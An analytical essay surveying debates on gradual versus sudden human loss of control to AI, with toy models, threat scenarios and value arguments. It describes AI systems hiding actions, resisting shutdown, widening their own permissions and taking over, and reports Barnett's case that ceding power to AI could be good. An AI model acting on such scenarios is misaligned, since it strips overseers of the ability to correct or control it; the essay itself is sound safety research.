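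Failures can also spread even when no one tries to repair them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have lost 10% of their control over each of the economy, culture and the state. Each year, each system keeps 70% of its own loss and adds 20% of the loss in each of the other two. Next year's loss in each system is then 7 + 2 + 2 = 11%, and after ten years it is about 26%. If each system added only 10% of the loss in each of the other two, its loss would shrink to 9% next year and about 3.5% after ten years.

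Nobody knows the real figures. Davidson points out that the economy, culture and the state start in fairly good condition, so the links between them might keep them that way, with wealthy citizens paying for the culture they like and electing governments that protect their wealth. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the links could just as easily make all three worse.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also respond to losses by protesting, organising and demanding new laws. In the example, if this resistance meant that 50% of each loss carried over instead of 70%, the loss would shrink by a tenth each year, even with the stronger links.

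### Could owners keep control?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the most detailed objections, and Kulveit and his co-authors answered several of them in the comments. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but doubts that machines would end up with the money. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push their wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax machine wages at more than 50%. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated but to remain with people.

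A co-author questioned whether competition would leave AI systems with nothing. Some companies earn more than their running costs, invest the difference and build up lasting advantages, and AI systems might do the same. He also doubted that ordinary people could live off their investments. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and better financial advice would not have changed that. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones. That seems right, and it means the rules favour a small group of people with access over everyone else, which is the outcome Davidson predicts.

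Kulveit's stronger reply is that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that income collected in someone's name may give that person no control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its predecessors collected, but today's king has very little say over the taxes or their use.

David Duvenaud, another co-author, adds the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the factories going up, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

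Commenters on Davidson's post found the comparison with kings misleading. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining power knowing that Louis XVI had been executed too. If AI followed the same pattern, AI systems would first have to seize some countries by force, and the rest would then give in peacefully. This is closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario. The aristocrats are a better precedent for a slow loss, but they lost their influence to other people rather than to machines.

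### Whom would obedient machines obey?

Davidson's main objection is that the argument needs misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people want. If AI systems are honest and obedient, he sees no reason why the people running the leading states and companies would lose control of them, though everyone else might. He guesses that everyone losing control even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

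Kulveit replied by asking whom a government's systems would serve. If they serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the institution needs, and no person will have real authority. If they serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. He thinks the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve it more than they control it.

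Davidson asked why those people wouldn't see the danger and change the systems' instructions. This is a good objection for a president who can give such instructions, but it is less persuasive for a department of 5,000 officials, because no official can change the system alone and each would have to explain why performance had fallen.

Another co-author thinks safe AI may exist but still be outcompeted. If a system that faithfully represents its owner's interests performs much worse than one that doesn't, firms under pressure may choose the less faithful system. The trading firms described above made a similar choice about human approval.

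The two sides disagree more about whether a president would lose control than about whether a benefit claimant would. If a few hundred people keep control and eight billion lose it, the loss is partial, but the claimant is among the eight billion. Davidson agrees that this could happen without a coup, as most people gradually become unnecessary to markets and politics. He objects to the claim that the few hundred would lose control too.

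### Who shapes what people want?

Davidson accepts one of the paper's points about culture. Beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children used to disappear along with those followers. If machines do the work, a society could hold such beliefs for much longer. But he expects people to decide which culture sells as long as they have the money. When a product leaves its users addicted and miserable, others can see this and copy people who are doing better.

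Kulveit thinks this partly reverses cause and effect, because culture largely produces the preferences that customers bring to the market. He points to anonymous social media accounts that influence right-wing American debate, though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have almost no economic power. He believes the accounts even influence Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

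One commenter gave a useful reason to think that flooding the market with machine-written content might achieve less than Kulveit fears. The French court read Voltaire although he was hostile to it, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If groups favouring human control paid for 1% of all machine-written content and their opponents for 99%, the 1% might still be about as entertaining, and readers could choose the side they preferred.

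*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because people whose values have shifted may want different things and feel no loss, whereas people who can't find work know it. This is possible but hard to test, because people have always influenced one another's tastes, and if contentment counts as a symptom, any survey result fits the theory. A fairer test would show people how a recommendation system had influenced them, give them an easy way to change it, and measure how many did.

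### Would people notice and stop it?

A gradual process leaves time to respond. Davidson expects the problem to become clearer as it develops, and thinks AI systems could help solve it. He also believes the leaders of a few states and companies could agree on limits, because they will deal with one another repeatedly.

The trading firms show when this works. Suppose each firm keeps human approval as long as its rival does, and drops it for good the year after discovering that the rival has dropped it. If γ is how much next year's profit counts compared with this year's, keeping approval pays when

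10/(1 − γ) ≥ 14 + 8γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be at least 2/3. Most firms are probably that patient. But if it takes two years to discover that the rival has cheated, γ must be at least 0.82. And if the cheat's early lead lets it earn 14 every year from then on, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

Much therefore depends on whether rivals can check on each other and whether an early lead lasts. Davidson acknowledges that one country's AI system could verify another's only by inspecting its code and training data, which the second country may refuse to allow because it fears spying. A co-author adds that the parties may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. He also thinks some leaders would knowingly let their AI take over later in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first.

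These obstacles are more serious for relative losses. If everyone were about to starve, even rivals would have strong reasons to cooperate. One commenter noted that AI advisers may be less likely to give enough warning of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. Davidson wrote the most convincing story he could, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete and people adopt beliefs that justify giving up control. He found it more plausible than he had expected, but still unlikely.

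Jedlička expects much more resistance than *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He thinks the skilled professionals AI threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that people would lose control everywhere at once, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

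The history makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human control unlikely, but resistance could still fail. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the screenwriters could strike only because studios still needed them. Differences between countries could help by preserving places where people keep control, or hurt if the countries that delegate most outcompete the others.

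### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of national income alongside the existing figures for labour and capital. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how much people interact with AI companions. For the state, they suggest tracking how complex laws become and how large a part AI plays in lawmaking, the courts and security.

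Sahoo combines four cultural measures into one index. They are the shares of widely consumed works and of distribution decisions that come from people, how much people interact with one another compared with AI, and the diversity of machine-made culture. The index is a weighted average,

C = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D,

with weights that add up to 1. Suppose people make 90% of works but only 10% of the decisions about who sees them, and the other two measures stand at 0.6. With equal weights, C is 0.55. A country that scored 0.55 on all four would get the same result, although its people would have much more say over what reaches an audience. C would also rise if a ministry of propaganda replaced its software with human censors.

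*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures alone don't show whether people have lost control. If everyone uses AI to write code, for example, they may have lost control of their work or may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned.

Existing statistics have the same weakness. For the economy, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output outside farming at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025. This figure measures pay, so it doesn't show how much control workers have. It can also fall because machines replace workers or because companies raise their prices.

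In culture, the music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, up from a tenth in January. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Listening is a better measure of what audiences choose than uploads are, but an imperfect one, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its automatic recommendations.

More than 80% of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. This share measures how much the government depends on people's incomes, including some income from capital. A sharp fall would mean that the government had come to depend less on those incomes, which is the first part of the tax chain, but it wouldn't show whether the government had stopped responding to citizens.

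To measure control directly, researchers would have to look at what happens when people try to overrule or replace an AI system. They could record how often a board, a ministry or a parliament tries, whether it succeeds, how long the change takes and how much it costs. If a ministry could switch to another system within a month in 2026 but needed three years in 2030, its officials would have lost some control even if the system's share of the work had stayed the same.

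## How a gradual transfer of control differs from a single loss-of-control event

A ministry can lose the ability to replace its software so gradually, over several years, that nobody could name the day it happened. Many warnings about AI instead describe a single event that leaves people powerless within about a week. These two kinds of loss can look identical on average.

Imagine a gradual world in which people cede 3% of their remaining control every year, and a sudden world in which they have a 3% chance each year of losing all of it for good. After t years, expected control in both worlds is

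0.97ᵗ,

which is about one half after 23 years. By then, people in the gradual world certainly have half their control left. People in the sudden world have either all of it or none, with about equal probability.

### Two worlds with the same average

Suppose researchers in the gradual world measure control every year, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. They can't tell the first year's 3-point fall from chance. If they compare each survey with the first, they can't be reasonably confident that anything has changed until control has fallen 14 points, which takes about five years. By then, though, they have a trend they can use to forecast.

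No trend precedes a sudden loss of control. Suppose someone initially considers a yearly risk of 3% and no risk at all equally likely. After 23 years without a loss of control, she should consider "no risk" only about twice as likely as "3%", because even with a 3% yearly risk, there is about an even chance of going that long without one. Many people would draw a stronger conclusion. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an engineering method of accident analysis to AI and warn that regulators may relax safety rules after an accident-free period that was only luck.

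People may not notice even a sudden loss of control after it has happened. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their causes or recover from them.

Responsibility is harder to assign when control passes gradually. If 300 agencies each cede a hundredth of a percentage point of control in a year, each can truthfully say that its decision made no noticeable difference. After a sudden loss, investigators can at least look for a trigger and for whoever approved the system, though they may still blame the wrong thing. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that investigators too often concentrate on the event that set off an accident instead of asking how the organisation let its safeguards decay.

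When control shifts gradually, people can also learn by trial and error. A country that tightens its rules in year 5 can see some years later whether it is losing control more slowly, and other countries can copy it. If control could be lost in a single event, people have to learn beforehand from tests and smaller failures, because they won't be able to apply the lessons afterwards. In 2026, for example, AI agents got into outside organisations' computer systems during several tests, and the companies running them contained the incidents.

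Suppose that in year 23 people in both worlds discover a way to stop any further loss of control. People in the gradual world still have half their control and can use it to try to win back the rest. In the sudden world, there is an even chance that people have lost nothing and an even chance that nobody has the control needed to apply the remedy.

The gradual world may not be safer, although this makes it look safer. Suppose people need at least 60% of their original control to pass and enforce a law that would restore the rest. The gradual world is certain to fall below that level in year 17, when people in the sudden world still have about a 60% chance of having kept all their control.

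### Active and passive, decisive and accumulative

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording explicitly includes losses that are extremely costly but possible to reverse.

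The report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine people's control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In a passive loss, people lose control without any such behaviour because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and the section on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind.

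Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged such a loss "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is unlikely. They didn't assess passive loss, so better results on tests for deception wouldn't show that people were keeping control.

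Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. This is the usual picture. Toby Ord, for example, explicitly treats an existential catastrophe as one decisive event, not several events whose combined effect is bad. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs build up and interact, weakening institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

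An accumulative risk therefore differs from the steady 3% loss in the gradual world, because it builds slowly but ends abruptly. Active and passive losses of control can each be sudden or gradual. An AI system that quietly widened its own permissions over ten years would cause an active but gradual loss. A hospital whose staff had forgotten how to schedule operations by hand could passively lose control in an afternoon if its software failed.

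Kasirzadeh's account helps connect harms that researchers usually study as ethical or social problems with the risk of a much larger disaster. Its weakness is that nobody knows how close a society is to the critical level. She leaves it to other work to set thresholds, and suggests combining risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Until thresholds are set, the hypothesis will be hard to disprove, because a society that hasn't collapsed may just not have experienced a triggering event yet.

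### Grading events by severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a spectrum. They reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. They could estimate an economic cost for 12 of these. They then graded the scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

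| Degree | What happens | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the two boundaries | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction | Around $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. They want a separate class for smaller failures because a broad definition of loss of control would include an AI coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, or a shopping agent that bought something without asking. If officials heard "loss of control" for every such incident,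 they might stop taking the phrase seriously.

The upper boundary separates disasters that people can eventually contain from those they can't. Strict loss would affect every country, even if it began in only one, so governments have a direct interest in one another's precautions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that each degree calls for different legal duties and emergency responses. Treating them alike could lead governments to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones. Stix and colleagues call all the boundaries approximate.

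They use the same cost estimate for both dimensions, severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. Their graph can't show a devastating event that people stop within an hour, or a minor one that continues for decades. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

Cost may be the wrong measure for a gradual transfer of control, because people can lose influence while the economy grows. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because its outcome is too uncertain for their method.

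Persistence also differs from reversibility, which is whether people still have a practical way to take back control they have ceded. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down. If an AI system locked a city out of its water network for a day, engineers might stop it from doing further damage but still need years to rebuild the controls.

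### When a loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes treating the amount of control people have separately from their prospects of keeping or regaining it. The paper scores meaningful human agency from 0 to 1, defining it as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this agency without supervising everything a machine does.

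The score shows only the direction of a change in agency, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 means less agency, but not necessarily half as much. The paper also leaves open how to account for the way influence is divided among people.

Under this proposal, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful agency and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A separate estimate gives the probability of avoiding this outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated systems run one country during an emergency, so its agency score is 0.1. Its courts, elections and trained officials are ready to resume work, so it has a 90% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. People in a neighbouring country have much more control today, with a score of 0.8, but that country is dismantling all three and has only a 30% chance.

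As the paper argues, a claim that a loss of control is permanent needs some reason to think that people will remain unable to restore it. Even a 30% chance doesn't mean that the neighbour's loss is already permanent, and a failure to regain control by a certain date doesn't prove that people never will.

How reversible a loss of control is depends a lot on which means of restoration count as realistic. One could define reversibility as the chance that people who wanted control back could get it within a given time and at a given cost. The table shows how much the time allowed matters if the chance of success is the same every year.

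| Yearly chance of regaining control | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

None of these losses is strictly permanent, because people would eventually regain control. But with a 0.1% chance of regaining it each year, most people alive today would never see that happen, and the benefit claimant and her children would live with the loss for the rest of their lives.

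The yearly chance of regaining control may also shrink as people who remember the old system retire and records disappear. If it starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that people ever regain control is only about 40%. Because the yearly chance never reaches zero, a loss can become permanent without passing an identifiable point of no return.

People can influence these chances. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classifies cases by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but argues that preparation can move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, engineers could give power plants physical shutdown mechanisms that only people can operate. An AI system that took over the plants' software would then still depend on electricity that people could cut off.

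A loss of control can be more or less reversible, at least while there are people who could take control back. Extinction is irreversible because it leaves nobody to do so.

### Why a yes-or-no test is still useful

Yes-or-no tests are still useful because some real arrangements have sharp thresholds. On Ana's committee, the machine's third vote left the remaining people with no control. A shareholder gains far more control by going from 49% of the votes to 51% than from 39% to 41%, and a party with just over a third of the seats can block a constitutional amendment that needs two thirds. Someone who followed only a smooth average would have no reason to pay special attention to these changes.

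Points of no return matter for the same reason. In the gradual world where people need 60% of their original control to restore what they lost, the loss in year 17 is no bigger than the losses in the years around it, but it is the most important one to prevent. If people know roughly where such a point lies, they have good reason to treat crossing it as a separate event.

Laws also need clear triggers. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Reliability comes in degrees, but a developer still has to decide whether a risk requires action. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, so a company has to decide whether an incident qualifies. Speed limits are similar, because danger rises gradually with speed but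 drivers and courts need a specific number to apply.

A fixed threshold can also let people commit to a response in advance. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards if their models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. Without such a threshold, a company that wants to continue can always argue that the next small step hardly differs from the last.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains hard to tell when a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. A badly chosen threshold for safeguards can also miss a gradual transfer completely. Suppose a law requires a public review whenever an agency hands over more than 10% of its remaining decisions in a year. An agency that hands over 9% of its remaining decisions every year will never face a review, even though it will keep only 39% of its original decisions after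 ten years.

A better rule would compare the total control handed over with a fixed baseline, and it could have several triggers. For example, a ministry might have to publish a recovery plan once replacing its software would take more than a month, and stop delegating more decisions once it would take more than a year. Officials would then be able to measure a gradual loss and still know exactly when they had to act.

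### How a slow transfer can lead to a sudden loss

A country could lose control both gradually and suddenly, and the gradual loss may make the sudden one more likely. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single fault to trigger a bounded or strict loss of control. People might create this state by giving capable systems wide powers in important settings, or a system might extend its own access. Everything may seem to be going well until the fault occurs, whether it is misaligned behaviour or an ordinary malfunction.

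Suppose the gradual world also has a yearly chance of sudden, total loss of control, equal to 5% of the share of control people have already ceded. If they have ceded 40%, the chance that year is 2%. The yearly chance starts at zero and reaches about 2.4% in the twenty-third year. The chance of a sudden loss over those 23 years is about 27%, which lowers expected control at the end from 0.50 to 0.36. A forecast that only extended the gradual trend would leave out this risk.

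Stix and colleagues think that a society in a state of vulnerability is very unlikely to avoid loss of control forever, because no complex technology has been free of unknown faults and every change to a system or its permissions brings a new chance of failure. They are right that a clean record can't prove a system safe. But repeated risks don't add up to certainty if they shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of ever losing control is only about 40%. The argument is therefore strongest where competition keeps adding new systems and permissions faster than engineers can make the old ones safe.

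Barrett and colleagues explain how safeguards can weaken while nothing goes wrong. Staff become complacent, and their understanding of a system goes out of date as the system changes. An event that the safeguards would once have stopped can then get through several weak points at the same time.

Dependence can also make people unwilling to intervene. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but don't, because their organisation relies on it, powerful interests support it, or they have staked their reputations on it. Suppose a fault appears in the software that runs a country's payments. If shops still take cash and banks still have branches, the central bank can switch the software off for a week with modest disruption. Ten years later, with the cash and branches gone, the same decision could leave people unable to buy food. Officials may then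 wait, letting a fault they could have ended in an hour spread for days.

Recovery would also be harder, because it would depend on courts, newspapers and public agencies that may already have weakened one another. Gruetzemacher recommends making supplies of food, medicine and power robust enough to survive an emergency shutdown. This would limit the harm from a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one when they need to.

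A slow transfer doesn't always make a sudden loss more likely. If an agency starts with minor decisions and keeps staff who can do the work by hand, it may find faults before they cause much damage. Stix and colleagues suggest that some small deviations could be early warnings of larger losses.

A sudden event can also cause a lasting transfer of control, even if people contain it. After a serious cyberattack to which people reacted too slowly, a government might let automated systems block payments and cut off networks without human approval. The transfer lasts if the government never withdraws those powers.

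Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and procedures for managing system changes, so that organisations find weaknesses before something triggers a failure. The ministry could go further and run its service without the software for one day each year. If the day went badly, officials would learn how much control they had lost while they could still switch the software back on.

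## How bad a partial loss of control would be

If people ended up with 1% of the control they might have had over the future and never got the rest back, some writers would call it one of the worst things that could happen, while others would barely call it a loss. They disagree largely about how much value people could still get from the 1%.

Let s be the share people keep and v(s) the resulting value, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved. On a proportional view,

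v(s) = s.

On one view, twice the resources can support twice as many good lives, and every good life counts equally, so people who keep 1% of the resources lose 99% of the value. On a small-share view, a billionth of the resources is enough to give everyone an excellent life and anything more adds nothing, so people who keep 1% lose no value.

Many views fall between these. The table includes an invented example in which value is the tenth root of the share, so each tenfold cut in the share removes about a fifth of the remaining value.

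| Share kept | Proportional view | Tenth-root view | Small-share view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.13 | 1 |

The two views differ on what people should risk. Suppose they can accept a certain 1% share or take a gamble with a 2% chance of keeping everything and a 98% chance of extinction. On the proportional view, the gamble is better, because its expected value is 0.02 rather than 0.01. On the small-share view, the gamble is much worse, because a 1% share is worth about 1. Most of us would refuse the gamble, which is some evidence against the proportional view. Its defenders can reply that nobody can picture the difference between a billion good lives and a trillion, so our intuitions about such cases are unreliable.

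In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best possible one, and "fussy" if few do. They think most plausible views are fussy. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, on a view where value rises in proportion to resources, a future is mostly great only if people use almost all the resources available.

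Defenders of an easygoing view usually imagine a large population living very well and free to do almost anything they like. If that is already more than half as good as any future could be, people don't need to settle distant galaxies to achieve most of the possible value. But then a second, equally happy population elsewhere would add less value than the first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every happy life matters equally.

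Keeping control doesn't guarantee a good result either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If there were ten factors and people achieved 80% on each, they would realise only about 11% of the possible value. Even if they lost nearly all their resources, the future would then be worse by at most that 11%.

### When a comfortable future counts as a catastrophe

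Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, treats existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Under both definitions, a future can be a catastrophe even if nobody in it is unhappy, because it is judged against what could have happened.

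Bostrom uses "flawed realization" to mean a catastrophe in which humanity develops mature technology but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can later put this right. He estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, and that the total could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length or more if future minds could run on computers across the reachable universe. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a contented humanity that could never leave Earth would achieve about one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible.

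Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* applies the same idea to one person. It counts a lifetime prison sentence as a "terminal" outcome alongside death, because the prisoner can never live the sort of life she aspires to, even with better food and a larger cell.

But Bostrom's "humanity" includes any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it could include AI systems. If they took 99% of the resources and used them well, Earth-originating life might still fulfil most of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings replace humans. Even AI systems that felt nothing could avoid a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

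The proportional view therefore needs a further term for what happens to the share people lose. If w is how well its new holders use each unit of resources, compared with how well people would have used it, the total value is

s + (1 − s)w.

If people keep 1%, the total is 0.01 when w is 0 and about 0.90 when w is 0.9. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value, and thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold. With a 1% share, the loss passes the 90% threshold only if w is below about 0.09, and the 50% threshold only if w is below about 0.5. So even people who care about every galaxy can't tell how bad the loss is until they know what the AI systems would do.

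A small chance of recovery doesn't make a loss of control much less bad. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future could still happen, but she thinks the takeover is a catastrophe because it makes that future so unlikely.

### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" can mean either that people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live very well, or that they suffer outright oppression. He finds the first future acceptable and roughly what we should expect from AI. He thinks the second would be much worse but is less likely. He says that even if people will become disempowered, it doesn't follow that this will be bad.

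Barnett has since argued that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could even be good. He compares people today to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost much of their power as a class, but many gained individually from cheaper goods, better medicine and investments in industry. The non-aristocratic majority gained a great deal in the long run. Few people now wish the aristocrats had stopped the factories to protect their position.

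David Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning, because they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Barnett can accept this, since the aristocrats could miss most of that wealth and still live better than their grandparents. Similarly, if an economy run largely by AI systems grew to 1,000 times its current size and people kept 1% of its income, they would have ten times their current income.

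Barnett also argues that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. We think it good that children grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and he would extend the same attitude to AI. He therefore thinks w in the formula could be high. He considers the line between biological and artificial minds a poor basis for policy, and cares more about whether a mind is sentient. Someone who cares only about humans would ignore the interests of AI systems.

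The comparison with the aristocracy is weakest on this point, because nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer and flourish, as everyone knew factory workers and their children could. Bostrom describes a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, in which there may be nobody to enjoy the wealth. If people ceded the future to such machines by mistake, w could be close to zero even if the process had been peaceful.

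### A billionth of the stars

Another argument for optimism is that people need very little of what the universe contains. Some of those who think the average person is already powerless argue that a billionth of the reachable stars would let trillions of people live in abundance. AI systems could give us that much even if they cared about us only slightly. Rich societies spend at least a thousandth of their income on foreign aid, a share a million times larger.

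Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, cites an estimate that the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies. A billionth of that is four galaxies. If each had 100 billion stars, there would still be about 50 stars for every person alive today. Some versions of the argument have hundreds of galaxies instead of four, because they start from all observable galaxies, most of which are too far away to reach.

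Nesov agrees that people may well survive with good lives on a tiny share. He expects this if AI systems care about people at least as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could save at trivial cost. But he still regards the outcome as an enormous loss. In *Levels of Doom*, he separates three futures that debates about AI often run together:

| Future | Do people survive? | Can they keep growing? |
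|---|---|---|
| Eutopia | Yes | Yes, with no fixed limit |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps in comfort | Only up to a limit set by their share |
| Extinction | No | No |

Nesov thinks a good future gives people the resources and freedom to become far more capable than humans are now, if they want to, and under their own direction. The amount of matter a mind has limits how much computing it can do, so people with a tiny share of it could never catch up with the strongest AI systems. They would also run out of energy sooner as the universe ran down.

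Warnings about extinction and warnings about permanent disempowerment need different answers. When someone warns that AI will kill everyone, a common reply is that AI systems would probably spare us because doing so would take so few of their resources. That may be right about extinction, but it doesn't address permanent disempowerment. Nesov notes that people who feel both powerless and content today may see little difference between disempowerment and a good future.

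He also thinks this makes haste unwise. If people waited 1,000 years to build powerful AI and kept most of the galaxies as a result, they would lose almost nothing by comparison. Bostrom similarly calls a delay of several million years "brief". But the loss would fall on people alive now, many of whom might otherwise have lived to benefit from new medicine. Those who care mostly about existing people have good reason to reject such a delay, and even a much larger share of the stars might not make up for the loss.

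### Would people be able to keep their share?

A small share is enough only if people can keep it. Barnett thinks the law could protect them. Retired people live on their savings without working. Each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, but courts and police protect us, so we don't live in fear.

One critic asks whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett has a partial answer, since people train AI systems and write the laws those systems will start with, whereas chimpanzees didn't design us. But strong parties don't always extend their laws to weak ones. European settlers took land from indigenous peoples while respecting one another's title deeds. AI systems could likewise enforce contracts among themselves but not contracts that humans hold.

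Optimists reply that such an exception might not be worth making, because AI systems have less to gain by taking human property as it shrinks as a share of the economy, and any that did take it might alarm the others about their own property. This could protect people who live far from anything valuable. The argument is less reassuring on Earth, where AI systems may want the land and sunlight that people are using. A billionth of the planet's land is about 15 hectares, so people would have to keep a much larger share of Earth while they waited for their share of the stars.

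In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that once institutions no longer need human work, competition between autonomous AI systems will shrink the human share of real resources until no people remain. He accepts that a planned succession could turn out well, but thinks the odds are especially poor if people lose control by accident.

The more wealth AI systems give to people, the faster they fall behind competitors that give nothing. Suppose two equally rich groups of AI systems each earn 3% a year, and one gives 1% of its wealth to people every year. After 500 years, the giving group holds less than 1% of the two groups' combined wealth. If it gives only a billionth each year, it is about 0.1% behind after a million years. Ordinary competition might therefore eliminate large gifts but not tiny ones. Distance could also help, because AI systems around one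 star couldn't easily attack those around another and might have resources to spare.

It is still uncertain whether AI systems would choose to leave humanity any resources. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats an analogy about AI systems that surround the Sun to collect its energy. They would give up only a tiny share of that energy by letting enough sunlight through to Earth, much as a billionaire would give up only a tiny share of their wealth by handing someone a few dollars, but billionaires don't hand each of us a few dollars. Others replied that rich people do pay to preserve rare species and historic objects, and that humanity as a whole would be much more noticeable than one person asking for money. Both sides have a point, but even if AI systems preserved humanity, people might have no more say over the terms of their survival than a species in a reserve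 does.

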